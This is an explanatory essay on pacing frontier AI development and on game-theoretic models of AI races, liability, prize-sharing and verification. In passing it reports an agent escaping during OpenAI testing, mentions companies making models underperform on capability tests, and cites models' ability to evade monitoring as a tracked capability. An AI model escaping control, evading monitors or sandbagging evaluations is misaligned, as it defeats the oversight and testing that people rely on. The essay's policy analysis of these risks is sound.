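OpenAI has suggested limiting capability directly. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, the pretraining loss, which falls as models improve. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

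Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea a week later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real cost, after an agent escaped. Their post didn't name the first limit, say who would check compliance, or propose a penalty.

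Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But it takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A summary of the reply by a Japanese news site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for several models:

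| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing its training mix or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies to get their gains from reinforcement learning instead, which may be more dangerous. Companies measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the criticism is hard to dismiss because all four models in the table are OpenAI's.

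Anthropic would rather track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these would be harder to game than a single number. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could still make a model underperform on the tests, but it thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model on the tested tasks and watching whether its scores jumped. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't measure hazard, because hazard also depends on how well a company guards its models.

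### Waiting periods and the power to slow companies down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies should slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He followed this in November with five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, general pacing, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

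Anthropic promised to limit its speed by waiting 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on stronger models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström supposes that rapid self-improvement might run through six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about as much as the deadline in Gan's model allows or somewhat more. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. A waiting period is at least easy to define and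 hard to argue with, and it gives evaluators some time with a model before it starts to shape its successor.

The strongest proposed legal power is in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would first have to choose a measure of capability, and they would face the same problems that Kaplan found with perplexity. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire transition takes at full speed in the AI Futures Project's example.

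## How a race changes the decision

A developer that keeps its hazard to 1 percent a month for 30 months runs a 26 percent risk of catastrophe. If four developers do the same, their hazards add up to 4 percent a month, and the total risk is

1 − e^(−4 × 0.01 × 30) = 1 − e^(−1.2) ≈ 70 percent

Each of the four developers has kept to a limit written for a single company, and a fifth could raise the risk to 78 percent without breaking any rule. A race also changes the decision itself, because each company compares building AI with letting a rival build it first, rather than weighing the gains from AI against the danger as a planner choosing alone would.

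### One tolerance for the whole field

A regulator can keep total risk from growing with the number of companies by capping the total and dividing it among them. A risk tolerance of 10 percent over 30 months allows a cumulative hazard of 0.105, or about 0.35 percent a month for all companies combined. An equal split among four companies gives each about 0.09 percent a month, which is about eleven times stricter than a cap of 1 percent a month.

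Equal shares are simple, but a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. Shares based on computing power would prevent that, but they would give companies a reason to buy more chips. The regulator could also sell the allowance and let companies trade it, as governments do with pollution permits. Companies that can reduce their hazard cheaply would do so and sell the allowance they no longer need, so the field would meet the same limit at a lower cost. But the companies most eager to race would probably buy the most, and such a market needs a far better measure of hazard than anyone has.

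Another option is to give the whole allowance to one joint project. If advancing to the next level of capability carries a 2 percent risk, four companies that take the step separately run a total risk of 7.8 percent, while a joint project runs the 2 percent risk only once. A joint project would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it, a danger that a limit on hazard doesn't address.

Foreign developers also use up part of the total. If Chinese companies created a hazard of 0.2 percent a month, an American regulator would have 0.15 percent left to divide, and if they created 0.35 percent, it would have nothing left. Under a fixed total, the regulator would therefore tighten its limits when a rival speeds up, whereas the AI Futures Project would loosen them.

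Adding the hazards assumes that each company could cause a catastrophe independently. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that catastrophe strikes if the least restrained version of a technology crosses an unknown threshold. Four equally reckless companies are then no more dangerous than one, so the risk in the example stays at 26 percent. A regulator would also have to apply the same limit to every company instead of dividing one among them, and exempting a single company could undo the protection. AI is probably between these two cases, since companies use similar methods but guard their models separately. A regulator who doesn't know where it falls should plan for the 70 percent risk that results from adding the hazards.

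### Why racers give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

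A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, n teams all choose the same safety level:

safety = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which capability can vary by 2 points and dropping every precaution gains 1 point.

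| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The percentages are the probability of disaster. More enmity raises it, as one would expect. More teams raise it because a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, and each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time. Information raises it because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. (With other values, more teams or more information can occasionally help.)

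The model assumes that safety affects competition only by slowing a company down, which is too pessimistic if safer systems are also easier to sell. It also leaves out accidents at companies that lose the race, which makes it too optimistic.

### A catastrophe that drops out of the calculation

Tan asks whether a big enough catastrophe would scare racers into waiting. Two players can each deploy an AI that is safe with probability π. The first to deploy pays an investment I and wins a prize V if the AI is safe. If it isn't, both players lose D. When second place earns nothing, the payoffs are

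leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. Both payoffs include the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels, and the threshold for the prize is V = I/π, where I is the investment and π is the probability that deployment is safe. With an investment of 1 and a safety probability of 0.9, the players deploy once the prize reaches about 1.1, whether each would lose 100 or 1,000 in a catastrophe.

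To break even, a leader needs a prize of 12 if D is 100 and 112 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range of prizes where leading beats following but still has an expected loss the "suicide region". For example, with a prize of 5 and a D of 100, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower expects to lose 10, so leading is better by 3.5. If D is 1,000, the expected losses are 96.5 and 100, and the difference is still 3.5.

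Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that shows everyone how bad things could get, won't slow the race unless it leads to new rules. Even learning that the AI is much less safe has little effect in this model. If π fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the prize needed would rise only from 1.1 to 2.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the cost of nuclear war counts against striking rather than canceling out. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody because the rival deploys anyway.

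The whole result depends on that last assumption. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 6.5 or 10. Tan excludes this outcome because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

### Making the leader pay for everyone

A planner who cares about both players counts the catastrophe twice, so they deploy only if πV exceeds I + 2(1 − π)D. In the example, the threshold is a prize of 23 or 223. Tan shows that imposing a private liability of 2D on the leader alone raises the racers' threshold to the planner's.

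The liability has to cover the full harm to both players, 2D. A liability of D, covering only the other player's harm, would be too small because the leader would also suffer a loss of D as a follower, so that loss doesn't affect the decision to go first. By the same reasoning, the liability would have to be 10D with ten players.

No company could pay this liability. If D is 100, the liability is 200, almost nine times the prize at which the planner would deploy. For human extinction, at $10 million per life, the total harm is $80 quadrillion, and nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore wants companies to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong.

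That trigger reduces the penalty needed. The formula assumes that the leader pays only if the AI is unsafe, which has a probability of 10 percent. If the penalty is certain, it can be ten times smaller, so 20 would have the same effect as 200. For extinction, the penalty would still be $8 quadrillion.

A smaller liability of 50, payable only if the AI is unsafe, would still help by raising the threshold from 1.1 to 6.7. But because most developers couldn't pay the damages from a large disaster, regulators couldn't rely on liability alone, and Tan calls the result a guide to direction, not a target.

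### When a large danger does restrain racers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the think tank RAND, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to finish gets A and the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

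Restraint by both countries is stable if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back. If first place is worth 100, second place 20, and x is 0.2, that gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. At a shared cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At a shared cost of 30, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first.

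| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 6, 54 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 54, 6 | 30, 30 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 does better by holding back too. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 bears the shared cost either way, so the cost cancels as it does in Tan's model, and Country 1 should also accelerate. In both models, then, accelerating is the better response to a rival who is certain to race, but the models differ on whether that certainty is justified.

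In this example, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 24/c, where c is the shared loss from a catastrophe. This threshold falls from 80 percent when c is 30 to 10 percent when c is 240. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters racing, as long as neither side is sure that the other will race.

The same change can be made to Tan's model. If there is a chance q that the rival would hold back too, the prize at which a player deploys becomes

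V = (I + q(1 − π)D)/π

With an even chance, it rises from 1.1 to 6.7 if D is 100 and to 57 if D is 1,000. The catastrophe cancels out completely only when q is zero.

A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar argument with the probability of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement not to build becomes stable once the chance of doom is above 10 percent, because building alone is then a bad bet. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect that threshold, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other. A commenter objected that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses different assumptions but also describes the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust. It argues that if superintelligence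 would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control.

Public statements by the heads of AI companies fit this version of the race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

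Restraint is stable only if both sides think the danger is large. If the United States put the shared cost at 30 and China put it at 10, China would accelerate, and the United States, expecting this, would do the same. Abraham and colleagues assume the two countries share one assessment, so their result supports joint research on the risk before any treaty.

Restraint also gets harder as the countries near the goal. In a version of the model where they choose again each round, they earn interim returns until one of them reaches it. If cooperation makes these returns higher, the fear of losing them can sustain an agreement. The returns matter less as the goal gets closer, so an agreement that has lasted for years may break down just when AI is most dangerous. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, which could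 have the opposite effect.

### Whether fewer racers are safer

Whether firms race at a loss can depend on the size of the market. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. These firms expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless the market exceeds a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, for much the same reason as Tan's players do. Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

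Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share into speed. The effect of giving every firm more resources depends on the critical size. In a market with few firms, firms can put extra resources into safety, so restricting chips there could reduce safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for mergers in some markets, and for a cautious public project that would compete with private firms.

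But in Polborn's earlier model, the one with the unknown threshold, the worst number of racers is usually two. Each player chooses how much restraint to impose, and less restraint improves its chance of winning. A small lead changes the odds of winning less among ten players than between two. If the prize is as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the pressure to take more risk is about half as strong with ten players as with two.

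The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can, so a team with many competitors has little to lose by neglecting safety. In Polborn's model, any player can, so a careless player bears the extra risk even if it loses. The escape of OpenAI's agents during testing suggests that a company can do damage without winning the race. That supports Polborn's assumption, but it also supports adding the companies' risks together, which again makes a race with more companies more dangerous. The evidence doesn't yet justify forcing companies to merge for safety reasons.

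In Polborn's model, one reckless company can also weaken the restraint of all the others. A player with tighter restraints than its rivals can relax them to the rivals' level without adding to the total risk, so all players end up equally restrained. How much restraint they can keep then depends only on the player that values winning most. If a small technical lead is very likely to decide the contest, all players drop their restraints completely, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

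### "We are safer than our rival"

A company that believes its rivals are less careful has a reason to stay in the race, and if it is right, its presence can lower the total risk.

In Tan's model, this belief is worth D × (π_self − π_rival) to the company that holds it, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the company puts its own probability of safety at 90 percent and its rival's at 85 percent, and D is 100, the premium is 5. The investment costs only 1, so the company would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The size of the catastrophe now matters, but a larger one makes the company hurry more, so the people most worried about AI have the strongest reason to race if they also trust themselves most.

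Tan finds versions of this argument in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. At most one of them can be right that their own company is the safest. When all of them act on the belief, each gives the others less time, and time is what makes an AI safe in this model. The probability of safety after researching for a time τ is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. If 24 months of research would make an AI 90 percent safe, deploying about four months early leaves it only 85 percent safe. A company that is really five percentage points safer than its rival therefore loses that whole advantage if the race costs it four months.

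Its head start also matters. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft paper (Currie 2026), places Jones's planner in a race between two teams. It takes the growth rate, yearly risk and value of life from Jones's example with log utility, in which the planner runs AI for 40 years at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. The loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner. If the leader is ahead by the equivalent of 3.6 years of AI use, it can choose what the planner would choose and still win. With half that lead, it has to run AI for about 140 years to discourage the follower, and the extinction risk rises to 75 percent. A careful company may therefore end up behaving like its rival if its lead is short.

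The argument is more convincing when a company binds itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when its safeguards lagged behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan explained that holding back alone wouldn't help if others kept going. Tan's model implies the same, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a credible promise is valuable because rivals would react to it. Which model is right depends on how rivals respond to a company that slows down, and nobody has measured that.

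An outsider can at least ask a company that makes this argument for evidence that independent assessors rate it safer than its rivals, and ask what it would do if those rivals agreed to stop. A company that wants to be first only because others are racing should welcome rules that bind everyone.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's second remedy gives the loser part of the winnings. A "windfall clause", for instance, is a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. If the follower gets a share S of the prize, the racers' threshold becomes

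V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

The threshold reaches the planner's only if the follower gets nearly half the prize, 47.6 percent if D is 100 and 49.8 percent if D is 1,000. Giving the follower a quarter raises the threshold only from 1.1 to 2.2. At exactly half, nobody deploys, whatever the price, because the leader alone pays for the investment.

Smaller shares do more good in a race with a clear leader. In Currie's example, the team with half the necessary lead could act as the planner would if the loser consumed 16 percent less than the winner rather than 30 percent less.

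Companies could share profits under an ordinary contract. For states, the prize is largely military power, which is much harder to split, and a loser could not make an overwhelmingly powerful winner keep a promise to share. Sharing might work better if it began before the race ended, for example through a joint project that gave both sides access to the same models.

### Checking what rivals do

Verification changes q, the chance that the rival would hold back. The table compares verification with the other remedies in Tan's example. Each figure is the smallest prize at which a racer deploys, so a higher figure means more caution.

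| Change to the race | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Follower gets a quarter of the prize | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Liability of 50 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Even chance that the rival would hold back too | 6.7 | 57 |
| Certainty that the rival would hold back | 12 | 112 |
| What the planner would require | 23 | 223 |

Trust is the only remedy in the table whose effect grows with the danger, without a regulator having to estimate D. It is incomplete because even a player who fully trusts its rival ignores the harm it might do to that rival.

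*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how quickly rivals would need to notice that a company had stopped. Two firms push a technology forward, and the risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a bounded level of technology, because a firm that stops at the right moment knows that its rival will follow. If they learn of a stop slowly enough, both may race until disaster, although each would prefer that they both stopped.

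In their numerical example the danger is extreme, and disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. If both firms are known to be willing to stop, endless racing is possible only if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to detect. Doubt about the rival's willingness makes coordination much harder, and faster detection doesn't always help. If each firm sees only a 10 percent chance that the other would ever stop, and detection takes two years on average, both might stop at once. If detection takes one year, neither ever stops, because each loses less by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when detection takes less than about ten months, because a firm that stops first can then expect a quick response from the other.

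Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger disappears once both firms stop development. If existing AI systems stay dangerous to operate, as in Gan's model, stopping development isn't enough to end the danger.

Tan also warns that although inspections keep things calm while both sides are far from the goal, a laggard that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe AI in self-defence. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, risk usually rises when teams learn how close their rivals are. Inspectors should therefore report whether a company has stopped or met a safety standard, but reveal as little as possible about how advanced its models are. That may be difficult, because they would find both kinds of information on the same computers.

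### A broker that charges for cooperation

Liability and prize-sharing need someone with the power to impose them, and there is no world government. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary alternative in which a neutral broker arranges deals between AI companies to share computing power, data or research. The companies would pay the broker a fee because finding and policing such deals on their own is expensive. The broker would spend the fee on safety research, which would raise the learning rate λ for everyone.

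The deals speed up the race, so the fee has to cover the resulting harm. Such a fee is called Pigouvian after Arthur Pigou, the economist who proposed taxing activities that harm others. A company that secretly bypassed the broker would lose access to future deals, a serious threat in an industry with only a few leading companies.

Kapelko assumes that companies would gain far more from a deal than they paid, but whether they would depends on the danger. If safety research and AI's value progress at equal rates, the fee formula implies that two equal companies gain from a deal only when the prize exceeds (1 − π)D. In Tan's example, that threshold is 10 or 100, close to the prize at which a leader would break even anyway. In most of the suicide region, the companies would turn the deals down. Their refusal would prevent some harmful acceleration but leave the broker with no money for research.

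Kapelko proves that the fund would eventually close the suicide region if the broker kept arranging deals. The proof requires the follower to earn something, and unless the follower earns a lot, the region closes very late. If the follower gets 10 percent of the prize and D is 100, the region closes only once the AI is 99.9 percent safe. The broker would therefore work much better alongside prize-sharing than as a replacement for it.

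The money must also go to research that doesn't make AI more capable. If too much of it funds capability research, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and Kapelko shows that arranging more deals can't fix this. The broker would have to tell safety research from capability research, which auditors would also struggle to do under limits on computing power.
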